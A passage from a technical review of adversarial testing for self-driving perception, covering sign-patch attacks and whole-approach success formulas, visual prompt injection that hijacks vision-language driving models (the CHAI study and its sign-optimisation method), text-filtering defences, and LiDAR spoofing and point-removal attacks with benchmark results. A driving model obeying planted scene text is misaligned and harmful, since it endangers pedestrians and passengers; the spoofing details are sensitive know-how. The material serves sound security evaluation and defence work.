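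Three runs can't rule out a moderately effective attack, since a pattern that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. The paper's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023 also seems too high. It includes all sales of five brands, although only four were tested, and assumes that every model of a brand has the same system.

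### Sign memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose that many production cars store a detected sign until they pass it, which would explain the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there, and C1 never did. An ordinary object tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, so these three cars must have another kind of memory, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

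This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a pattern never works in the first half of an approach and always works in the second, so its average success rate per frame is 50%. An attack meant to hide a real sign would fail every time, because the car stores the sign during the first half, while an attack meant to make a false sign appear would succeed every time, because the car stores the false sign during the second half.

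But memory doesn't explain why only C2 was fooled. C2 has sign memory, and C1 resisted every attack without it. The two successful patterns must have kept C2 from storing the stop sign throughout a slow approach, three times out of three. The study found memory to be "one potential major factor", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The production detectors may differ from the substitute models in ways that make these patterns ineffective, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check.

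### Two formulas for a whole approach

Let t be the shortest time for which a car must detect a sign in order to store it. At speed v, the car travels a distance vt in that time. If it can detect the untouched sign from a distance d, the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

windows in which it could store the sign. Suppose the attack works in each window with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work in all m windows, so its chance of success is x multiplied by itself m times:

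P(hiding) = x^m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every window. It fails in one window with probability 1 − x and in all of them with probability (1 − x)^m, so

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With a per-frame success rate of x = 0.5 over m = 5 frames, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack on 96.9%. If only the per-frame rate were reported, both would appear 50% effective.

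Real success rates vary with distance, so Wang, Xie and colleagues measured a rate f for each of n equal stretches of road and replaced x^m with (f₁·f₂·…·fₙ)^(m/n). They reprinted the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors at up to 30 m, and averaged the scores over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer columns average results for six detectors that the attacker had not used.

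| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Surprisingly, RP2 and FTE do better over a whole approach as transfer attacks than with full knowledge of the model, probably because their success rates vary with distance. With full knowledge, FTE succeeded in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 m, and one rate that low makes the product of the rates over the approach very small. Averaging the transfer results over six detectors evens out the rates, and one easily fooled detector can also keep the average score high.

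The formulas can reverse a comparison between attacks. SIB's white-box hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as its appearing attack, but it scored only 45.1% over a whole approach, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack. The formulas can also make an improvement look pointless. SIB placed a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range, which raised the per-frame rate of an appearing attack by about 22 percentage points. The whole-approach score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked somewhere on nearly every approach.

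### Where the formulas can mislead

Windows on the same approach are not independent. They share the same print, sunlight and detector, so a pattern that fails in one window is more likely to fail in the next. In the extreme case, the pattern works in every window on a share x of approaches and in none on the others. Hiding and appearing attacks then both succeed at rate x, and m no longer matters. For cases in between, let a share r of approaches be all-or-nothing and treat the rest as independent:

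P(hiding) = r·x + (1 − r)·x^m

P(appearing) = r·x + (1 − r)·(1 − (1 − x)^m)

With x = 0.5, m = 5 and r = 0.5, hiding succeeds 26.6% of the time instead of 3.1%, and appearing succeeds 73.4% of the time instead of 96.9%. Hiding can never be easier than appearing at the same success rate per window, since an attack that works in every window also works in at least one. But the size of the gap depends on the correlation between windows, which the formulas leave out. Testers who have recordings can avoid assuming the windows are independent by counting the whole approaches on which the detector never found the sign for long enough to store it.

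The storage time t matters just as much. The parked-car experiment showed that one second is enough, but the true value could be far shorter. For RP2 at 25 mph, the measured rates give a whole-approach score of 10.5% if t is one second and 1.1% if it is half a second. The published 6.6% is an average over such values, so it is not a prediction for any particular car.

RP2's original 56.8% is also too high, for a reason unrelated to memory. It includes success rates of 99.9% and 100% at 20 to 30 m. An earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), reports the same rates for RP2 and also how often the detector, YOLO v2, found the untouched sign. YOLO v2 never found the untouched sign beyond 20 m, and between 10 and 20 m it found the altered sign slightly more often than the untouched one. The pattern reduced detection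 only within the last 10 m, but the average had no control for the detector's short range and counted signs it would have missed anyway as successful attacks. Part of the fall from 56.8% to 6.6% therefore comes from correcting for those misses.

### Low speed and dashboard displays

A slow approach gives a car more chances to detect a sign. Covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If the storage time is one second and the windows are independent, an attack that works in 90% of windows would hide the sign on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The car-park tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. However, blur at higher speeds could spoil the pattern, so the effect of speed needs testing at road speed on a closed track.

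In the display test, a late detection also counts as a failed attack. If a car at 25 mph needs 10 m to stop and doesn't display the stop sign until it is 5 m away, it will cross the line even though the driver sees the correct sign on the display. A test of the vehicle should record where the car first detects the sign and where it stops.

Wang, Xie and colleagues drove the cars by hand and watched the screens. They showed that a pattern can keep a stop sign off C2's display, but didn't test whether it would make C2 drive through a junction. The driving function might use detections that never reach the display, apply a different threshold, or use a map. No map could have contained the temporary signs on the roof, so maps can't explain why attacks failed there, but on a public road a map could reveal a sign that the camera missed. A tester can log the internal detections with the manufacturer's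 help, or otherwise switch on the driving function at a closed track and measure the braking, provided the car is designed to respond to signs.

The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the individual cars. This protects owners while a manufacturer works on a fix, but nobody else can repeat the test on C2 or check whether an update has changed the result.

### A later test of appearing attacks

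The NDSS team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their claim that appearing attacks would be easier came from the formulas and from academic detectors. Later in 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* supplied some evidence from production cars. Its 97% success rate against two commercial systems came from driving two cars past generated pictures ten times per scenario. The pictures stood either directly ahead or to one side, and an experimenter in the back seat watched for a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next run.

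The result fits the prediction but is not a clean test of it. The pictures came from a newer method that also transferred better between academic detectors, and the team did not try a hiding attack on the same cars. They also measured success by the display again. A fair comparison would use hiding and appearing attacks of similar per-frame strength on one car at the same speed.

### Closed-loop tests

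In a closed-loop test, the car's braking and steering determine what its sensors record next. When the test is simulated, a tester can count missed stops and lane departures without putting anyone at risk, and can repeat a run with one component changed.

Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed, altered stop signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They then simulated a car, deleting detections of the stop sign to match the measured rates and passing the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The simulated car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks had hidden it in up to 71.2% of frames overall. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and YOLO v3 still found the sign altered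 by SIB in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m.

They then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road that matters, from the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign to the last point at which the car can still stop. They also gave small, distant views of the sign more weight, because an approaching car records more of them. A sign's size in the image is

s = L·f / D,

where L is its real size, f the focal length and D the distance. At constant speed, the number of frames recorded around size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally.

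The redesigned attacks raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. FTE's violation rate against YOLO v5 rose from zero to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph, where the car can stop in a shorter distance, it reached only 10%, and that required a further adjustment to the pattern. This is another reason to doubt that tests at 5 mph are a good guide to what happens on faster roads. The failure of the older attacks is also poor evidence of safety, since an attacker who knows the braking distance can design an attack for it.

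The simulation has a weakness similar to that of the formulas, because it deleted detections at random within each stretch, while real misses may come in runs. A tracker that drops an object after six missed frames in a row will often keep the object when 60% of frames are missed at random, since the chance of six straight misses starting at any given frame is only about 5%. If the same misses came in clusters, the car would lose the sign more often. The count of zero violations for the older attacks may therefore be too low. The tested trackers also dropped a missing object after at most 40 frames, so the results don't show how well the redesigned attacks would work against a car that stores signs until it passes them.

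Researchers can also put the altered object into the simulated world and let the driving software process the images itself. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, did this with three complete driving programs from a public competition that uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They placed patches on a road and tried to make each program stop or steer wrongly. The stopping attack worked on all three. They also tried two other patches on one program, TCP. One was random noise and the other was optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting, and neither stopped the car.

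The steering attacks misled the models without diverting the vehicles. A patch made TCP's model plan a left turn into the opposite lane, yet the car kept going straight. TCP compares the planned path with the next GPS target on its route, and steers towards the target if the two differ too much. When the researchers disabled this rule, the car left its lane. With another program, NEAT, the attack still failed after they disabled the equivalent rule, probably because of the controller that turns planned paths into steering commands. None of the three programs ran in a deployed car, as far as the researchers knew, and all relied on cameras without LiDAR. The tests covered only two places in one simulated town, so they show that ordinary control software can stop an attack but not how often this would happen in production cars.

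Closed-loop tests also show that a single detection is not always enough for an appearing attack to work. The car has to detect the false stop sign early enough to change its speed, regardless of what it later stores or displays. The pictures from the later production-car study made a simulated car stop in all ten runs. Three older types of false stop sign, also tested in ten runs each, never made it stop because the car detected them only at short range, too late for the planner to react.

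The choice of success measure also matters for driving models that plan a path directly from images. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an optimised patch achieved a 100% attack success rate against all four planners on one recorded drive, but the largest rise in collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture also reached a 100% attack success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate.

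Small physical vehicles are a cheap step between simulation and a track test. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of model cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s, and the cars steered well off their normal course. Such a test includes a real camera and real steering, and it can expose a fault in the test setup before anyone books a track. It can't replace a run with the production vehicle, because the model cars had a single camera and a much simpler control system than a road car.

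## Testing driving models that obey written text

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, to help decide what the car should do. Such a model may handle a scene that no engineer wrote a rule for, such as a worker holding up a handwritten detour sign. But it can also read any other words in view, and nothing in the image reliably distinguishes a road authority's sign from a stranger's. Someone can therefore try to change what the car does by holding up a sign. Security researchers call this visual prompt injection, after prompt injection attacks, in which text planted in a web page or email redirects a chatbot.

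### How words in the scene become a driving decision

DriveLM, a research driving agent, gives a vision-language model six camera images, three from the front and three from the rear. The model answers a series of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, and the agent uses the answers to choose an action such as "brake" or "turn left". A written command can change that choice even if the answers about the pedestrian are correct.

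Misleading labels cause a simpler error, in which the model misidentifies an object, as with the altered signs in earlier sections. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify the object as whatever the label named. A later benchmark of 99 vision-language models found that misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes such labels from text that a model follows as an instruction.

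A driving model may identify every object correctly and still follow a written instruction in the scene. In one trial with a small robot car, GPT-4o's output described another vehicle ahead and included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision. The model still selected the action to proceed, and its explanation cited a sign on the other vehicle as a reason to think this was safe. It would have passed a test of object detection. Measuring how often the action changes when the sign appears gives stronger evidence of the sign's effect than the explanation does, because the explanation is generated text and may not reflect what caused the decision.

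### Choosing the words and their appearance

That trial comes from *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of written commands in driving scenes, conducted at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. In the study, the attacker can place a sign in the camera's view, knows the model's task and prompt, and can query the model, but can't see its internals or touch the vehicle.

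The attacker has a set of images I₁ to Iₙ of the kind of scene in question, and looks for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ].

Here g pastes the sign into an image, p is the text prompt, f is the model and yᵢ is the action the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model outputs that action and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the images on which the sign works. As with the patches on ordinary signs, using many images helps the attack keep working when the view changes. But here the attacker sees only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

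CHAI therefore splits the search into two stages. To choose the wording, a separate language model proposes short commands, and the program pastes each one into the images in high-contrast colours. The language model then uses the results to propose more commands. Burbano and colleagues limited the list to ten phrases to save queries. In the second stage, the program searches combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, repeatedly sampling near those that worked best.

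A sign's appearance can determine whether it changes a driving model's decision. In one street scene, a one-word sign did not change DriveLM's decision to stop for pedestrians, but the same word in different colours made it proceed. Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance overall, but their driving results support this only weakly. When the target action was to proceed, the full method succeeded on 84.2% of images with GPT-4o, compared with 66.2% for phrases from the list in plain colours and 58.3% for a random phrase from the list in optimised colours. The random phrase also came from the method's first stage, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary phrase would do. The plain-colour result is the most useful to testers because it suggests that they can expose the weakness with simple lettering before trying a search over colours.

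### What the 81.8% success rate counts

Burbano and colleagues ran DriveLM with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. They selected street images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which a wrong command could cause a collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle, and added the signs digitally. They counted an attack as successful on an image if the model's output matched the attacker's chosen action. The reported 81.8% for GPT-4o is therefore the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded, measured without a moving car.

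The correct action for each scene was defined as DriveLM's most frequent answer over eleven runs without a sign. This allows for random variation in the answers, but if DriveLM usually got a scene wrong, its wrong answer counted as correct.

The 81.8% comes from the images used to design the signs. The table gives the rates for street images not used in the design, then for the robot car. The "no sign" columns show how often the model chose the attacker's action without a sign.

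| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the new street images, the sign raised GPT-4o's rate by about 80 percentage points and InternVL's by only 18. The evidence that the sign affected InternVL is weak, because the model's error margins with and without it overlap. InternVL's 51.3% rate alone would overstate how easily the sign hijacks the model, since it often chose the dangerous action with no sign present.

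Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found that GPT-5 read text in images well but mostly ignored it when planning. Evaluations should therefore test what a model does with text, not only how well it reads it.

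For the physical trials, Burbano and colleagues placed a second robot vehicle in front of the first, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs and took pictures with the car's camera in different light and positions. The paper defines success as making the car move forward and collide, but the evaluation it describes used photographs, so the percentages probably count commands rather than collisions. A UC Santa Cruz press statement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), describes the printed signs overriding the car's navigation as it drove itself through a university corridor, but doesn't give the number of drives.

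The robot-car tests had no blank-board control, because the object that carried the sign was also absent from the runs without a sign. The object alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's rise of more than 80 points, but it could explain some of InternVL's smaller rise.

The drone tests went further than the driving tests by letting a simulated drone complete its landing. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. The paper has no comparable count for driving, and the team applied its rain filter only to the drone images. DriveLM followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but these were single examples without success rates. They are still a reason to test signs in other languages, which a defence built around English commands may miss.

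### From research models to production cars

The CHAI study tested two general-purpose models, neither of which is the software of a car on sale. Burbano and colleagues left models trained for driving to future work. They justify this choice by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow general-purpose models to run on them, but they cite the documentation of PX4, an autopilot used mainly in drones. The 81.8% therefore can't be used to estimate the risk in any production car.

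GPT-4o is also an old model, but newer ones have the same weakness in other tasks. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that text injected into images succeeded 47% of the time against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models in a study of wearable devices and found that navigation was among the most affected tasks and that stronger reasoning did not necessarily help.

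Chang and colleagues came closest to replicating CHAI in driving, though on a small scale. They edited a street image so that a billboard appeared to order a right turn, and a model instructed to drive ahead turned right instead. They also reproduced CHAI's drone-landing attack on another model, Qwen. Both are illustrations without success rates, so they support the claim that written text can redirect a model, but not CHAI's figures.

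The damage a bad answer can do depends on how the rest of the car uses it. Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, takes camera images, a text prompt and the car's recent path. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and then generates the path to drive. *VLADriveBench* (2026) explains that the component generating the path uses both the image features and the written reasoning. A false command in the reasoning can therefore affect the path directly, although the image features may counteract it.

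Other designs put a separate planner after the language model. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) describes one called Senna, in which the model chooses a high-level action and the planner converts it into an accurate path. This doesn't by itself protect the car, since the planner may accurately carry out a bad command. *AutoAgent0* (2026) limits the model further. When the car is stuck, the model picks a recovery manoeuvre from a fixed list. Other software generates and verifies the path, and uses a fallback if the model's answers are invalid. A false sign could still lead the model to pick the wrong manoeuvre. The verifier could reject a path through a pedestrian, provided that it has the pedestrian's location.

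These studies do not show which production cars use a vision-language model or what they use it for. A tester has to ask the manufacturer whether the model's output reaches the planner, what it can change, and which component can reject it. If the model only describes scenes for passengers, a written command may produce a wrong description without changing how the car drives.

### Defences that still let the car read

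Removing all text from the images would stop written commands, but it would also remove instructions the car has to follow. In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues (2026) point out that agents need to read stop signs, that not all signs are static, and that it is hard to tell which are legitimate. All three difficulties occur together at roadworks.

Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed any embedded instruction from the input to an image-editing system based on GPT-4o. The filter cut the success of misleading text to zero, but the system then followed none of the helpful instructions either. Even without a filter, a driving model ignored a "Road Closed" sign in one of their edited street scenes. A model that ignores text would look very secure in a test that contained only attacks.

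Their defence calls the model three times. The first call transcribes any text or symbols in the scene. The second compares them with the user's instruction and with rules for the setting to judge whether they are helpful or misleading. The third plans the action. Across seven kinds of injected text in the image-editing task, misleading instructions succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, and the system followed at least 80.7% of helpful ones. The defence also handled both street scenes correctly, ignoring the billboard and stopping for the closed road, but two scenes are too few to estimate a success rate for driving.

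It has three weaknesses that matter on a road. If the judging step accepts the text as helpful, the system discards the user's instruction and plans from the text alone, so one misjudgement can leave the car following an attacker's sign. An attacker can also word a sign to get past the judging step. Chang and colleagues found that signs stating the task was already complete remained a threat, because the transcription turned them into ordinary text injections. Finally, the system needs three calls, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 14 m for every second it waits for an answer.

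Simpler defences have not done well so far. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three: telling the model to treat the image as data, lowering the image's resolution to blur it, and extracting the text separately. None brought the attack success rate near zero on all three models, even though the attacks weren't adapted to the defences. *QuISE* edits text that is irrelevant to the question. This could remove an advert, but a false order to turn might survive because it is relevant to the question of what the car should do.

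According to UC Santa Cruz, its team plans to work on authenticating written instructions. The CHAI paper expresses scepticism about this approach outside closed settings, because a public street has no fixed list of people entitled to instruct a car. It argues that the car should instead decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and task. For example, a sign might justify stopping on a clear road but should never justify driving into a pedestrian.

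### A test with four kinds of text

The following test uses one junction on a closed track. The car's route goes straight ahead, and a soft pedestrian dummy stands in the side road to the right. A roadside board keeps the same size and position, and only its text changes.

| Condition | What the board carries | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | Continue straight on |
| Irrelevant text | A shop advert | Continue straight on |
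| Legitimate traffic text | A temporary road-closure sign with a diversion to the left | Stop before the closure or turn left |
| Conflicting text | An unofficial order to turn right | Continue straight on |

In some extra runs, testers should move the dummy away and put the same right-turn wording on a genuine diversion sign. Chang and colleagues point out that the same words can guide a car around a roadblock in one scene and off a cliff in another. With these runs included, a defence can't pass just by blocking a list of phrases.

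The tester scores what the car does, because a model can describe the dummy correctly and still turn the car towards it. *ICR-Drive* (2026) likewise recommends closed-loop simulation over fixed questions and answers. The test should also record response time, because a correct answer is still a failure if it arrives after the car has passed the junction. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

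Two further checks help explain a result. The tester can run the model in software without the images. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty et al., 2026) found that models sometimes gave confident driving advice without any image, so a sensible answer doesn't prove that the model used the scene. With access to a model like Alpamayo, the tester can also replace its written reasoning while keeping the images the same, as *VLADriveBench* did. If the path changes, the written reasoning affects the driving; if it doesn't, the tester should look for another way the sign could affect the path.

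Two differences summarise the runs:

C = P(turns right | conflicting text) − P(turns right | blank board)

L = P(stops or turns left | closure sign) − P(stops or turns left | blank board)

C measures how much the false order changes the car's behaviour, and L measures how much the genuine sign changes it. With a good system, C is near 0, L is near 1, and the car continues straight past the blank board and the advert. A defence that ignores all text scores 0 on both measures and fails, because the car drives into the closed road.

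## Testing LiDAR and radar against false and missing echoes

Printed patterns and written commands change the light that a camera records, but they have little effect on LiDAR and radar, which send out their own signals and measure the echoes. LiDAR and radar receivers also pick up signals from other sources, so an attacker can add false echoes or suppress real ones.

### Range from a pulse's travel time

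A LiDAR unit fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times its return. The light travels to the object and back, so the range is

R = c·t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. A delay of 100 nanoseconds gives a range of 15 m, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. The sensor combines the range with the direction in which it was pointing to place one point, and repeats this to build up the point cloud.

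A LiDAR sensor calculates range from the arrival time of any pulse it accepts, including one sent by an attacker. If an attacker at distance D records the sensor's pulse and sends back a copy after a delay τ, the copy arrives 2D/c + τ after the sensor fired. The sensor then computes a range of D + cτ/2, so the false point can't be closer than the attacker. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) credits Petit and colleagues with the first replay of this kind. To place a point closer, the attacker must predict when the sensor will fire and send the false pulse before the sensor's own pulse reaches them. Shin and colleagues later placed points very close to the victim, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020).

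Attackers can also remove real points. Many sensors favour the first or strongest return and discard any that arrive too soon. Sara Rampazzi, quoted in Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*, explains that the sensor picks a false near return over the real one and then discards it, which leaves no point in that direction. *You Can't See Me*, presented at a security conference in 2023, used this effect to hide obstacles. A cruder method floods the receiver with pulses at a very high rate, so that the sensor keeps choosing false ones and the object's points scatter. This method doesn't require knowing when the sensor fires.

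### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Recent sensors have two features that make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse is sent, so an attacker can't predict it. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the sensor accepts a return only if its gap matches. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had already called a related defence, varying the pulse's waveform, probably the most appealing because it was cheap and quick to act.

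In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that random timing stops attacks that rely on prediction, including precise injection, but has little effect on a flood of pulses. They also found that fingerprinting blocks most of the flood. However, the sensor has to tolerate small timing errors, so if false pulses arrive often enough, some will match the expected gap by chance.

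In stationary tests on two fingerprinting sensors, the Hesai AT128 and XT32, an ordinary flood of pulses removed at most about 20% of the points. Concentrating the pulses on the moments when the sensor scanned the target removed 100% of the points on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32 within a 20° sector.

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but the extra pulses need more laser power, which could endanger eyes or shorten the sensor's range. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDAR units from interfering with each other, so finding them on a data sheet isn't evidence that a unit resists attack.

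A second LiDAR is a limited backup. Sato and colleagues point out that units covering the same area interfere with each other, so a vehicle with several may still cover each area with only one. An attacker could also use several spoofers.

### From 140 points to thousands

The 2020 survey cites a 2019 experiment in which learned object detection made spoofing difficult, since a few stray points don't look like a car. Later attacks could inject more points and arrange them better. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of structured points grew from 140 in the 2020 study to 4,200 with PLA-LiDAR, a 2023 system. PLA-LiDAR produced false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on two older detectors. A 2025 attack reached 16,000 points, but used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser.

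These counts come from different sensors and methods, so they are only a rough measure of progress. *Navigating Threats* (2024) lists five aspects of spoofing capability: the number of points, control over their distance, pattern, and three-dimensional shape, and success against a moving vehicle. A tester should record all five, because a thousand scattered points may do less harm than a few hundred in the shape of a car.

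Attacks on moving vehicles were the last to succeed. In the earlier physical attacks that Sato and colleagues surveyed, the longest range was 15 m and the highest vehicle speed was 5 km/h.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues tried to remove a pedestrian from the point cloud of an approaching car's roof-mounted LiDAR by aiming a roadside spoofer at the sensor from up to 110 m away. The pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane. A person drove the car along a private road at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed.

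The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with and without an attack, calculated from the published detection rates. The team used the ordinary flood against the Livox Horizon, a recent sensor, and the concentrated version against the AT128, which uses fingerprinting.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
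|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On the Horizon, the attack clearly caused the misses at most distances. On the AT128, the attack made a large difference beyond 30 m, but at 20 to 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. Within 10 m, the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack, which suggests that the runs with and without the attack differed in some other way. The paper's main claim of at least 96% success down to the braking distance therefore applies only to the Horizon.

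Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to the spoofer, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so didn't fire. They expect better equipment to fix this, so manufacturers shouldn't treat the weaker close-range results as protection.

To test injection, the team used the Velodyne VLP-32c, an older sensor with a predictable scan, and created a false wall ahead of the car. At 60 km/h, the wall averaged 1,016 points at 20 to 30 m and 248 at 50 to 60 m. The paper argues that a wall of this size would make hard braking inevitable, but a person was driving, so these runs didn't test that claim.

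The team tested automatic driving at lower speeds, using the open-source software Autoware on a small vehicle with the VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. With the flood attack, it hit the car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for the false wall and stayed there. The team doesn't report how many times it repeated either test. The software detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a learned detector, so the results may not apply to other vehicles.

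The attack also assumes a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. According to the team's conference slides, the spoofer cost about $2,300, plus $10,000 for supporting equipment, and took a lot of engineering work. That is far more than a printed sticker costs, but an organised group could easily afford it. The team informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies before publication.

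False points can also disrupt positioning, because many vehicles locate themselves by matching the point cloud to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on a LiDAR-equipped robot's self-positioning during long-distance travel. It introduces a score for how vulnerable this matching is to spoofing, which testers could use to choose test locations. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that such an attack makes the vehicle drift only if LiDAR dominates its combined position estimate.

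### What ATLAS tested

Road trials can compare only a few sensors and detectors. ATLAS, released in June 2026 by researchers at Georgia Tech, simulates attacks on recorded drives so researchers can test many detectors on the same attacks. It contains twelve altered versions of 195 drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long. The original drives have about 39,000 point clouds, at ten per second, so the twelve versions total more than 460,000. About half of these contain no attack, because each version alternates 3.2 seconds of clean data with 3.2 seconds of attack.

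Six versions contain a phantom vehicle made of points copied from a real vehicle elsewhere in the dataset. The phantom has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points, and either stands still on the road or keeps pace with the car. The simulation deletes real points that the phantom would block and phantom points that real objects would block.

The other six versions remove 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide around a real vehicle. These shares are based on Sato and colleagues' stationary measurements of the AT128. On the XT32, the share fell to 38% at 60°, so ATLAS models the sensor that is easier to blind over a wide angle. Nobody has yet checked the benchmark's ranking of detectors with a real spoofer.

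An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the phantom's box by at least 0.7, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. A removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real vehicle's box by that much. This strict limit makes injection look harder and removal look easier. A car might still brake for a badly placed box around a phantom or a real vehicle, but the first case would count as a failed injection and the second as a successful removal.

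The removal rates also exclude frames in which the simulated spoofer failed to fire, so they are higher than they would be for a whole attack.

The table gives attack success rates for seven of the twelve versions. The clean score is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, on the unaltered data. A small phantom has 100–200 points and a large one 500–1,000.

| Detector | Frames used | Clean score | Large phantom, keeps pace | Small phantom, stands still | Large phantom, stands still | Removal, 10° | Removal, 20° | Removal, 40° | Removal, 60° |
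|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 16% | 32% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 20% | 37% | 84% | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 14% | 33% | 87% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 18% | 34% | 85% | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 18% | 37% | 84% | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 18% | 45% | 75% | 94% | 84% | 59% |
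| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 19% | 46% | 73% | 100% | 83% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 23% | 54% | 72% | 99% | 82% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 21% | 50% | 68% | 99% | 79% | 50% |

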